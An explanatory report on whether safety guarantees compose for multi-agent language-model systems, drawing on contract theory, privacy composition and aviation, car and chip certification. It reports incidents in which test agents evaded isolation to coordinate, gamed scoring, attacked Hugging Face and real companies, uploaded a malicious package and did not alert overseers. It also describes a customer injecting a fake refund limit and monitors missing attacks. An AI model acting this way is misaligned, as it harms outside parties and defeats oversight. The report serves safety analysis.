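Teams didn't always do worse than the coordinator. When each clinic patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, a team of GPT-5.6-terra agents handled 89.6% of urgent cases, compared with the coordinator's 89.9%. More communication didn't always help. Opus 5's clinic team did better when its agents couldn't message each other directly. With firmer instructions about booking, Opus 5's team reached 95%, compared with the coordinator's 84%, though the coordinator hadn't received those instructions. In the computing setting, teams of four or eight Claude agents beat the coordinator once Paliskara and colleagues added a lead that ranked the jobs by value.

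### The agents that were supposed to be alone

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a group, although OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from each other. They were among tens of thousands of agents it had started on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can use a given security flaw to break into a program. Some agents found a way to leave messages, and others soon joined in. About 700 later took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

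The best account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They examined the logs of about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

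Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the given flaw couldn't be used to break in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs have this problem. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They were trying to get around a check of their methods that OpenAI wasn't using.

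All three explanations are probably partly true here. Agents began looking for ways to cheat before they found each other, so the single agent already had a fault. The group also had abilities that a lone agent lacked. For example, some agents ruined their own chances of completing a task to gather information for the others.

There are also signs that agents amplify each other's behaviour. Among 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a way in. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

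The data can't show how much of the behavior each explanation accounts for. Nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks with working isolation, so there is no comparison group. The investigators mostly received logs from agents that had used the message board, which reveal little about the tens of thousands of other agents. They couldn't question the main model, and its training was outside the scope of their investigation. According to one researcher, agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

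METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the logs, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

The incident matters for testing because evaluators normally treat each run as a separate measurement. If agents share answers, a thousand runs no longer give a thousand independent results. Isolation between agents had already failed once. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July and approved new experiments the next day, but by 8 July agents were communicating again.

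### From experiments to products

The experiments are better at identifying causes than at predicting how often a product will fail. Srinivasan and colleagues gave agents goals they couldn't meet together, and Vaid gave them tests they couldn't pass honestly. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Most real tasks are possible, so failures are probably rarer in ordinary use.

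But businesses sometimes give impossible instructions. A shop might tell its assistant to settle every complaint within an hour and never to pay a refund before the goods arrive, even though parcels take three days. The Hugging Face attack shows that a group of agents can respond very badly to impossible tasks even when no researcher plants the first cheat. However, the attack happened during a test, with some safeguards switched off, and mostly involved a model that no customer could use. None of these sources measures how often groups of agents fail in everyday products.

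The range of models is also limited. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, and Vaid tested just one model from Anthropic. Newer models may do better, but an integrator can't assume this, because the most capable model in the sepsis experiment had by far the largest gap.

When one company controls a team of copies, it makes sense to test the team on its actual task, with the messages and records it will use. The company can also appoint a safety lead and see whether the results improve. This is harder when the agents belong to different companies. The shop could put one copy of its own model in charge of the others, but it couldn't authorize that copy to change the delivery firm's agent.

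## What is a compositional guarantee, and when does it hold?

An online shop can't change the delivery firm's agent or test its own assistant with every message that agent might send. But it can ask each supplier to state what its component will do and under what conditions, and work out what these statements imply together. If they imply something about the whole assistant, the shop has a compositional guarantee. Computer scientists have studied this kind of reasoning for decades and know fairly precisely when it is valid.

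### Contracts

An assume-guarantee contract can be written as a pair (A, G), where A is the assumption about a component's surroundings and G is the component's guarantee. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives an example very close to the refund assistant. The assumption is that an authorisation service supplies valid information, and the guarantee is that an agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

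*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) formalizes this idea by treating a component M as the set of its possible runs. The assumption A and the guarantee G are also sets of runs. M satisfies the contract if every run of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee, or M ∩ A ⊆ G. Runs in which the assumption fails don't count, so an agent that received a false limit could refund a million dollars without breaking its contract.

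A bad refund can therefore mean either that the agent broke its guarantee or that its surroundings broke the assumption. Xiao and colleagues' software reports the two failures separately, which would help the shop work out whose component to fix.

When two components run together, their contracts combine into one. The combined guarantee is that both guarantees hold, so G = G₁ ∩ G₂. The combined assumption is A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), where ¬ means "all runs outside". The second term is there because one component may supply what the other assumes. A run that violates either guarantee can't happen if both components satisfy their contracts, so the combined contract doesn't need to exclude it. The formula works only if each guarantee is written to include the runs in which its own assumption fails. Delahaye and Caillaud prove in two lines that if each component satisfies its own contract,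 the pair satisfies the combined one.

One contract can safely replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. This helps an integrator whose suppliers keep updating their products. If a new records tool's contract meets this condition, the integrator doesn't have to redo its reasoning about the rest of the assistant.

### Chains and circles

The simplest way to combine contracts is in a chain. Suppose one component guarantees G₁ whenever A₁ holds, and a second guarantees G₂ whenever A₂ holds. If G₁ implies A₂, then both guarantees hold whenever A₁ does, so the integrator only has to check A₁.

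Components often rely on each other, though. Rushby's *Compositional Certification* gives the rule one would like to use here: if one program guarantees P provided that Q holds, and another guarantees Q provided that P holds, then together they guarantee both. This looks circular, and Abadi and Plotkin's *A Logical View of Composition* notes that the rule is "not sound in general".

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows this with two tiny programs. One controls a number c and keeps copying d into it, while the other controls d and keeps copying c into it. Both numbers start at 0.

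Suppose one program repeatedly copies d into c, another repeatedly copies c into d, and both numbers start at 0. If the guarantees are "c is always 0" and "d is always 0", each program satisfies its guarantee if the other does, and both guarantees hold when the programs run together. If the guarantees are instead "c eventually equals 1" and "d eventually equals 1", each program still satisfies its guarantee if the other does, but both guarantees fail because the programs running together only ever copy 0.

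The difference is that "always 0" can only fail at a particular moment. One of the numbers would have to change first, and the program controlling it would then have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its contract rules out. So if both guarantees have held up to some step, they also hold at the next one, and by induction they hold throughout. "Eventually 1" doesn't fail at any particular moment, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Computer scientists call properties that can only fail at a particular moment safety properties, whether or not they have anything to do with danger.

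The refund assistant could have the same problem. Suppose the shop's agent is sure to pay eventually if the delivery agent eventually confirms the return, and the delivery agent is sure to confirm eventually if the shop eventually pays. Both contracts may be accurate, and the customer could still wait forever.

Even for safety properties, the circular rule needs carefully written contracts. Two other programs might both change their numbers from 0 to 1 at the same step. Both assumptions are then false over the whole run, so neither program has broken a contract that requires its guarantee only if its assumption is true, yet both guarantees have failed. Abadi and Lamport solve this by requiring each guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption. Abadi and Plotkin also require the two guarantees to describe separate processes. If both contracts guaranteed the same thing,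 each would amount to "this will be true if it is true", which any component satisfies.

Another option is to avoid circular reliance. In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) study contracts that apply to whole runs and in which each component makes separate assumptions about its neighbours. They prove that such contracts ensure the intended behaviour of the whole exactly when each component's guarantee implies what its neighbours assume about it and no chain of reliance leads back to its starting point. An integrator can remove a loop by treating its components as one large component, but then has to analyse that component as a whole.

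Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow agents' guarantees to depend on each other in a circle. Their software checks a whole set of guarantees together before any agent relies on the others, and it handles only safety properties. Maier, in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, proves that any compositional circular rule that never leads to a false conclusion will fail to reach some true ones.

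### The refund assistant, step by step

Suppose a customer paid $40 for a kettle that arrived scratched, and the shop's rules authorise a refund of up to $15 if she keeps it. Three contracts are enough to guarantee that no refund exceeds the authorised limit. Here, "the shop's agent" means the language model together with its instructions and the connecting software.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
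|---|---|---|
| Records tool | The shop's records and refund rules are correct | It returns the authorised limit for the order |
| Shop's agent | It receives the authorised limit | It never requests a refund above the limit it is given |
| Payment tool | Only the shop's agent has the payment password | It pays only what the shop's agent requests |

Let L be the authorised limit, ℓ the limit the agent receives, r the refund it requests and p the amount the payment tool pays.

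1. The records tool returns the authorised limit, so ℓ = L.
2. The agent never requests more than the limit it is given, so r ≤ ℓ.
3. The payment tool pays only what the agent requests, so p = r.

Therefore p = r ≤ ℓ = L, and the customer gets at most $15.

The records tool's guarantee satisfies the agent's assumption, so the shop doesn't have to check that assumption separately. The shop still has to make sure that its records are correct and that nobody else has the password. If both are true, the guarantee holds for the whole assistant. It would still hold if the shop changed the language model, as long as the new agent satisfied the same contract.

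Now suppose the shop gives the delivery firm the payment password so the firm can compensate customers for lost parcels. The delivery agent mistakes the scratched kettle for a lost one and requests $40. The password is valid and the amount is no more than the original charge, so the payment tool pays. Steps 1 and 2 still hold, because the limit was correct and the shop's agent requested nothing. Step 3 fails, because r is zero and p is $40.

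None of the three components has broken its contract. The payment tool's guarantee applied only while the agent alone had the password, and the shop changed that. Retesting the language model would not reveal the problem.

### When guarantees hold only most of the time

A language model will probably exceed its limit occasionally, so the shop has to add up error rates, as with the four bought parts earlier. If the connecting software counts as a fifth component and each of the five breaks its contract in at most 1% of cases, the sum, called the union bound, is 5%.

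But the calculation leaves out the assumptions. Suppose each component also relies on a condition that fails in 5% of cases. The bound is then 5 × (1% + 5%) = 30%, and 25 of those 30 percentage points come from the assumptions. If the suppliers halved their components' error rates, the bound would fall only to 27.5%, whereas it would fall to 17.5% if the shop halved the rate at which the assumptions fail. Suppliers' tests usually measure the 1% error rate, so the shop could easily have precise figures for only the smaller part of its risk.

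The 30% bound applies only if all five assumptions concern things outside the system. When one component's guarantee supplies another's assumption, as with the records tool and the agent, the sum already includes the chance that the assumption fails. If only two of the five assumptions concerned things outside the system, the bound would be 15%.

When every component has to work, the guarantee depends little on whether their failures are independent. Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two components each satisfy their contracts with probability 90%, the pair does so with probability at least 81%, provided that their random inputs are separate and independent. Without independence, the union bound still gives at least 80%. Their theorem doesn't apply directly when one component's output is the other's random input, as often happens in the refund assistant, but the shop can use the union bound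 instead and get nearly the same guarantee.

Independence matters far more for safeguards that back each other up. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of improper refunds, and a refund gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 1% of improper refunds get through, but if they miss exactly the same ones, 10% get through, as many as with one monitor.

| Event | If failures are independent | Worst case |
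|---|---|---|
| At least one of five components fails, at 1% each | 4.9% | 5% |
| The same, with five assumptions that each fail 5% of the time | 26.4% | 30% |
| Both of two monitors miss an improper refund, at 10% each | 1% | 10% |

A shop that wrongly treated its monitors as independent could therefore underestimate its risk tenfold. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions would be a poor pair of monitors because they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

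The figures are also uncertain, because suppliers estimate them from a limited number of tests. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems that contain learned components, accounts for this by multiplying the confidence levels when the tests are independent. If the shop were 95% confident in each of the five 1% figures, it could be only 77% confident that all five were correct and that the 5% bound therefore held.

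### A cost that adds up by theorem

Some privacy guarantees compose in a similar way, and others don't compose at all. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an example with two hypothetical hospitals that publish anonymised patient records. Both use k-anonymity, which means each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others apart from the patient's illness. The first uses k = 4 and the second k = 6.

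Alice's employer knows that she is 28 and has visited both hospitals. Four of the first hospital's records and six of the second's could be hers. Only one illness, AIDS, appears in both groups, so the employer learns her diagnosis. Each hospital met its standard, and no larger k would rule this out. Ganta and colleagues tried the attack on two real census databases and confirmed that k-anonymity and several of its variants are vulnerable. They add that these methods weren't designed for cases where other organisations publish data about the same people.

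Differential privacy avoids this problem. It limits how much any one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes. For every possible output, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of that output by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* explains that the simplest way to achieve this is to add a little random noise to each published number.

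If the shop publishes one set of statistics with a privacy loss of ε₁ and the delivery firm publishes another with ε₂, the combined privacy loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. *Composition Basics* gives the short proof. The first release changes the probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so together they change them by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). With ε = 0.1 for each, the maximum factor is about 1.11 for one release and 1.22 for both. Neither company needs to know how the other adds its noise, and an integrator could work out a bound for the whole from one number per supplier.

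The standard version of the theorem also requires analysts to fix the costs in advance, according to *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026). If they instead choose the cost of each new query after seeing earlier answers, the simple sum still works as long as software blocks any query that would exceed the total budget. But some more precise methods of adding up costs can understate the true loss when costs are chosen this way. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) also warns of common mistakes in implementing the mathematics.

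### Conditions for relying on a guarantee

The refund assistant and the privacy example depend on the same kinds of conditions:

- Any assumption that no component supplies must hold in actual use.
- Components must affect each other only through declared channels.
- People must be able to state the property exactly, for the parts and for the whole.
- If the argument multiplies probabilities, someone must know how the failures depend on each other.

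Rushby requires that components affect each other only through their known interfaces, even when something breaks or someone is trying to cause harm. But programs can also interact by sharing memory or processing time, or through the physical equipment they control, and these undeclared channels are easy to miss. The three programs that leaked a secret by making each other wait used such a channel.

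Language models add another, because they read instructions, data and other people's messages all as text. Suppose the customer with the scratched kettle writes "Authorised limit: $40" in her message, in the same format that the records tool uses. If the agent takes this as its limit, step 1 of the derivation fails, even though the records tool returned the correct figure. She could set ℓ through a message that the shop had thought of only as a complaint.

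Rushby also requires a property to be meaningful both at a component's interface, where examiners can check it, and when components are combined. "No refund exceeds the limit" passes this test because it compares two numbers. "The assistant treats customers fairly" is a harder case, since it is unclear what fairness would require of a payment tool.

Even an exact property may not be the one the shop needs. The guarantee derived above covers each refund separately, so the agent could refund $15 twice for the same kettle without violating it. An assistant that never refunded anyone would also satisfy it.

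### A false assumption in Anthropic's tests

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, a model had to find secret information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards its released models have, to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that testing without safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In the corresponding contract, the assumption is that the test environment has no connection to the outside world, and the guarantee is that the test harms nobody outside it.

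The assumption was false. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

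Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By September it had changed its mind, judging in a longer assessment that the models' conduct was also misaligned because they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target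 was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

These two explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the false assumption was necessary for the harm. But a contract permits anything once its assumption fails, and a developer should want limits on the model's behavior even then. The developer could add a second contract with a weaker assumption, such as one that requires the model to stop attacking whenever there is strong evidence that its target is real, and Mythos 5 would have broken that contract.

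Tests in which the first assumption always holds can't show whether a model satisfies the second contract. Anthropic has now built its first hacking test that has no permitted solution and gives mixed signals about whether the targets are real. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

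Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught the original incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The two failures had the same cause, so multiplying the model's failure rate by the monitor's would have underestimated the risk.

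## How do aviation, cars and secure hardware certify a whole made of parts?

Makers of aircraft, cars and bank cards also build products from other companies' components, and they have to show that the finished product is safe or secure. All three industries let them reuse a supplier's evidence about a component without repeating all the work behind it. But the evidence is valid only under the conditions the supplier assumed, and someone still has to assess the finished product.

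### Reusable software in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, as Rushby points out, though it also authorises some equipment separately. A company that writes an operating system for aircraft computers therefore can't get the system certified, but can get an acceptance letter for it by following the voluntary procedure in the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004).

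The developer starts from DO-178B, an industry standard that lists objectives for aircraft software, such as testing the code against its requirements. For each objective, the developer claims full, partial or no credit, states its assumptions, and lists the work left for the integrator. Full credit means that no one has any work left to do, so an objective that leaves the integrator a task gets only partial credit, even if the developer has explained exactly how to do it.

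The assumptions can be very specific. For example, the developer might assume that the integrator will use the same compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions. An integrator that uses a different compiler loses credit for every objective that relied on this assumption.

The developer also writes a data sheet that summarises the component's functions, limitations, assumptions, unresolved problems and possible safety concerns at its interfaces. The online shop would find a similar sheet for its language model useful.

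The integrator has to confirm that the assumptions hold and complete the remaining objectives. It checks whether the software has enough time and memory on the actual computer, and traces how the component and the other programs affect each other's data. The developer usually can't do this because the results depend on the rest of the system. The integrator must also consider how each unresolved problem would affect its own aircraft, since a bug that is harmless in one system could be dangerous in another.

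The FAA writes the acceptance letter only after it has approved a product that contains the component. Acceptance in one project does not count as approval in the next, but another company can use the same component without a new review of the underlying data if it stays within the letter's limits and nobody identifies a new concern.

The letter does not cover changed versions of the component. After a change, the companies involved have to analyse what it could affect. The FAA gives some thresholds for concern, such as having less than 5% of memory or 10% of processing time to spare. A safety order about one aircraft system can end the component's reusable status everywhere. The developer has to keep a list of every company that uses the component, and they all have to share reports of problems in service.

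### Several programs on one computer

Aircraft makers used to give each function its own computer. In integrated modular avionics, several programs share hardware, which saves equipment but means one fault can affect several functions. The industry standard for these systems is DO-297, published in 2005. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) explains how to apply it. EASA, the European regulator, recognises the equivalent European standard, ED-124, in *AMC 20-170* (2018).

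The standard divides the initial approval into four tasks.

| Task | What the companies have to show | Can another project reuse the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Module | The shared computer provides its stated resources and keeps programs apart | Yes |
| Application | A program works within the computer's stated conditions of use | Yes |
| System | All the programs work together on the computer as configured | No |
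| Aircraft | The system works once installed | No |

The FAA accepts a system only after it has accepted the modules and applications inside it. It issues reusable acceptance letters only for those parts, so an aircraft maker can't use an earlier aircraft's system approval as evidence for a new aircraft.

The conditions of use, which DO-297 calls the usage domain, work much like the assumption in an assume-guarantee contract. They can be narrow. Software accepted on one processor isn't automatically accepted on another from the same family. If a supplier tested a module for the vibration in an aeroplane, an integrator putting it in a helicopter has to justify the difference or repeat the test.

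The FAA can cancel a letter if the component contributed to an accident, or if its developer worked from wrong or incomplete requirements that could make an aircraft less safe. Cancellation prevents new projects from reusing that version, but it doesn't ground the aircraft that already contain it. For those, the FAA has to issue a separate order.

Accepted components can also form a combination that nobody has approved, because each may exist in several versions. The FAA strongly recommends that the system automatically check its configuration and report any invalid combination in a way that keeps the aircraft grounded until someone corrects it.

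### Car parts without a car

Car suppliers often develop a part before they know which vehicles will use it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, allows this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". It can be, for example, a microchip, a piece of software or a whole subsystem.

The danger of a fault in a car part depends on the vehicle. ISO 26262 grades the strictness of safety requirements from A to D, according to how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the relevant driving situation occurs, and how easily the driver could regain control. A supplier designing a part without a specific vehicle in mind can't carry out this analysis, so it assumes a grade and designs the part to meet it.

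Suppose a supplier develops a controller for an electric parking brake, assuming that the brake must never engage at speed, that this requirement has grade D, and that the car provides a reliable speed signal. The supplier records these assumptions, usually in a safety manual, along with the controller's safety functions, known failure modes and installation instructions.

The car maker then analyses the hazards of its own vehicle and compares the results with the supplier's assumptions. If the car's speed signal can freeze, for instance, the assumption is false. Unless the car maker can show that the difference doesn't affect safety, it has to change the car, perhaps by adding a second speed sensor, or get the supplier to change the controller. The car maker also has to test the integrated system and validate its safety in the vehicle.

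ISO 26262 doesn't require an outside body to certify the part, although many suppliers pay for this. A car maker can learn from a label such as "certified to grade D" how rigorously the supplier worked towards the requirements it assumed, but not whether those requirements suit the car.

A change to the part, the vehicle or the way they connect requires a new analysis of its effects, as does putting an unchanged system into different surroundings. The EU AI Act's rule on substantial modifications, by contrast, does not cover changes in a system's surroundings.

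### Software on a secure chip

A bank card or passport typically contains a chip from one company and software from another. Their makers often have them evaluated under Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products. The developer states what the product protects, against which threats and in what surroundings. A laboratory examines the product against this statement, and a certification body, often a government agency, issues the certificate.

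Repeating the chip's evaluation for every new card would be slow and expensive. In a composite evaluation, the laboratory that examined the chip writes a report for the laboratory that will examine the finished card. The report describes the attacks the first laboratory tried, how well the chip resisted them, and what the card's software must do for the results to hold. For example, an attacker might use a laser to make a chip skip an instruction, so the chip maker may require the software to check important results twice.

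The second laboratory doesn't repeat the analysis of the chip. It confirms that the card contains the certified version, that the software follows the chip maker's instructions, and that the security claims for the chip and the card are consistent. It then tests the complete card and tries to break into it, because software can expose a weakness that the chip's evaluators had no reason to look for.

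The evidence about the chip can expire even if nobody changes the chip, because attackers get better. Germany's certification body, the BSI, normally accepts a chip report in composite evaluations for up to 18 months. It won't rely on the report if someone has since succeeded with an attack that the laboratory considered infeasible.

Reusing an evaluation saves every integrator work, but a single oversight in it can leave all of them exposed. In 2017 Nemec and colleagues discovered that a software library on certified Infineon chips generated weak encryption keys. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, as well as other products around the world.

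### Why separation matters

All these arrangements rely on components behaving inside the product as they did when examined. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft replacement for the 2013 guidance, describes the ideal for aircraft computers as "composability", meaning that adding a program doesn't invalidate what engineers have verified about the programs already there. The aircraft maker can then verify programs separately, without retesting each one on the complete system.

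This is possible under Rushby's condition that components affect each other only through known interfaces, even when something breaks. The architecture has to prevent interference, because a faulty program might break its supplier's promise not to interfere.

Aircraft use partitioning, which gives each program its own area of memory and its own share of processing time. If a cabin-lighting program gets stuck in an endless loop, the operating system stops it at the end of its time slot, and the fuel program runs on schedule. The lighting program can't overwrite the fuel program's data either, because the hardware blocks access to that memory. The fuel program's developer therefore doesn't need to know how good the lighting software is.

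The guarantee now depends heavily on the partitioning, so engineers have to examine it very thoroughly, but they can do this once for many programs. Rushby adds that partitioning mechanisms combine well, so a partitioned computer and a partitioned network together form a larger partitioned system.

Partitioning alone is not enough for a compositional guarantee. It provides composability, which Rushby's *Beyond Integration* distinguishes from compositionality, the property such a guarantee requires. To get compositionality, engineers also need an argument about what the components achieve together, such as one based on contracts.

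Partitioning also does not cover the physical equipment that components control. Rushby's example is the European rocket Ariane 5, which exploded on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and relied on an assumption that held for that rocket's flight path. Ariane 5 flew a different path and produced a value too large for the software to handle. The main and backup units ran the same software, so both failed. Partitioning could not have made the assumption true for the new rocket.

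### The fuel computers on the flight from Hong Kong

Rushby uses another case to question whether certification to existing standards works. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340-600 with two fuel-management computers was flying from Hong Kong to London. The "healthiest" computer was supposed to control the outputs, including a data bus, which carries signals to other computers.

In Rushby's account, one computer could no longer send signals on the bus, but the system rated it the healthiest and gave it control. Backup systems didn't take over because the two computers hadn't both reported failure. Two engines shut down, and the crew found the aircraft critically low on fuel and landed in Amsterdam.

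The official investigation report, *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007), supports the outline of this account but not all of its details. It found that only one engine stopped. Another began to lose power but recovered when the pilots opened valves that let it draw fuel from other tanks. The aircraft had enough fuel to reach London and landed with almost 23 tonnes, but the fuel computers had stopped moving fuel into the tanks that fed the engines.

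The failed computer was also probably already in control and kept it. According to Barnett, the other computer "may have been" in worse health, which would explain why it didn't take over. Investigators couldn't confirm this because both computers passed later tests, and their memories had overwritten the records of the earliest faults. The preliminary bulletin that Rushby cites, from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2005), also presented this explanation only as a possibility.

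The automatic fuel transfers stopped almost eight hours before the first engine lost power. The pilots got no warning because the fuel computer in control was responsible for sending it, and that computer's outputs had failed. A separate device could also detect low fuel, but the designers had set the warning computers to ignore its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. One was still working, so they ignored it.

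This failure spread through known interfaces, so partitioning alone wouldn't have prevented it. The designers had assumed that either fuel computer, if working, would warn the pilots. That assumption was false when the working computer wasn't in control, so the backup depended on the system it was supposed to back up.

The case is only partly an example of sound components combining badly, though. A processor inside the fuel computer should have detected the missing warning and shut the computer down, but software errors prevented this. Better testing of that component might have kept the engine running.

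Barnett recommended that a computer with failed outputs should never be in control, and that the separate low-fuel signal should always trigger a warning. Airbus changed the software and wiring. European rules already required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and all helicopters, but not on large aeroplanes, where designers relied more on automation.

### Can anyone assemble safety from parts?

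Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system and that engineers cannot make a system safe by making its components reliable. Nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining a single valve. Leveson considers it meaningless even to call the valve safe without saying where it will be used, since a valve that is harmless in one plant might be deadly in another.

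Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the spacecraft's legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded, as engineers knew they could. The software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so making either more reliable wouldn't have helped.

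This is a strong objection to judging a system's safety by adding up component failure rates. It is weaker against certification in these three industries, because none of them relies on component approvals alone to conclude that a product is safe. The FAA still approves the whole aircraft, car makers analyse hazards in the actual vehicle, and security laboratories attack the finished card. Rushby notes that an aircraft's initial certification always covers the whole system, and that the FAA reserves the right to look inside any component.

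But anyone who gives this reply accepts much of Leveson's point, because the arrangements reduce repeated work on components without removing the need to assess the whole. Rushby would like certifiers to be able to approve a system without looking inside its components, but he accepts that this "may not be fully achievable".

Rushby argues that assessing only the whole is no longer credible, because companies buy so many components that integrators understand less about what is inside their products. A whole-system assessment can also miss an interaction. The A340 had passed one, yet nobody had noticed that a single failure could silence both low-fuel warnings.

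The disagreement is largely about whether engineers can identify the important interactions in advance. A contract for the Mars lander could have stated that the legs send a signal only on landing, and a check of the legs would have shown this to be false. But someone would first have had to realise that the software relied on the legs behaving this way. Leveson's approach starts from the accidents that engineers want to prevent and works down to the components, which gives them a better chance of finding such assumptions. They can then write the assumptions into contracts, so the two approaches can be used together.

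### What carries over to AI

Much of the paperwork would transfer easily to AI. The AI company could give the shop a data sheet stating that its model followed instructions in 99% of test conversations, that the tests contained no messages from other companies' agents, and that the shop must test the model on such messages itself. This would be partial credit in the FAA's sense. The AI company could also tell its customers about newly discovered failures, and treat its test results as expired once someone finds a new way to manipulate the model. The shop could set its connecting software to stop issuing refunds whenever the model's version differs from the version the shop tested.

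Fixed specifications are harder to transfer to language models. Aircraft software developers write down what a program must do and link each requirement to code and tests. The payment company can do the same for its tool, because a valid instruction has a definite form. But nobody can list the right response to every message a customer might write, and the AI company can't point to the part of a language model that implements a given rule. A data sheet for the model would therefore have to rely much more on test results, which are weaker evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar messages.

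The older schemes also assume that components change slowly. If every model update cancelled the previous acceptance, as the FAA's procedure requires, the shop might have to repeat its checks several times a year. The AI company could keep old versions available for longer, but the shop would then miss improvements, including security fixes. Aviation has a milder version of this problem. The FAA acknowledges that processors go out of production so quickly that reused software will probably have to run on different hardware.

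Separation carries over to the software around a model, but not to the model itself. The shop can run the payment tool on a separate computer, keep the tool's password from the delivery agent, and block every other route to the money. These barriers work whatever the model outputs, but the shop has to test them, because OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to leave each other messages.

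The model has no internal equivalent of the protected memory that separates the cabin-light program from the fuel program, because instructions and messages all reach the model as text. Partitioning can ensure that the delivery agent's reply arrives only through the approved channel, but it can't stop a misleading reply from changing what the model does next.

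## Can systems built on language models be given such guarantees?

A misleading message can change what a language model does, and nobody can write a complete specification of which outputs would be wrong. Researchers who want guarantees for products like the refund assistant have therefore mostly left the model unverified. They let it output anything but check each tool request before it runs. If software rejects every refund above the limit, the limit holds even when a customer's message leads the model to request more.

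The guarantee then depends on what the checking software can see, and on somebody writing the right rules.

### Checking the sequence of actions

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It records the agent's tool calls in order and compares them with a set of contracts. Some contracts concern a single call, such as a refund above $42. Others depend on what happened earlier, such as a rule that no refund may come before an approval, or that an agent may make at most two transfers. A filter that examines each call separately can't enforce the second kind, because every call in a forbidden sequence may be acceptable by itself.

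The contracts are formulas in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually". Software turns each formula into a small state machine that reads the calls one by one. For the approval rule, the machine starts in a state meaning "not yet approved". If the agent requests a refund in this state, ContrAgent rejects the call and tells the agent to check the policy first. An approval moves the machine to a second state, which allows refunds.

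ContrAgent can't enforce a rule containing "eventually" by blocking a call, because no single call breaks the rule. For example, if the agent has to send a confirmation after every refund, ContrAgent reminds it at the end of the session and records a violation if the agent still doesn't send it.

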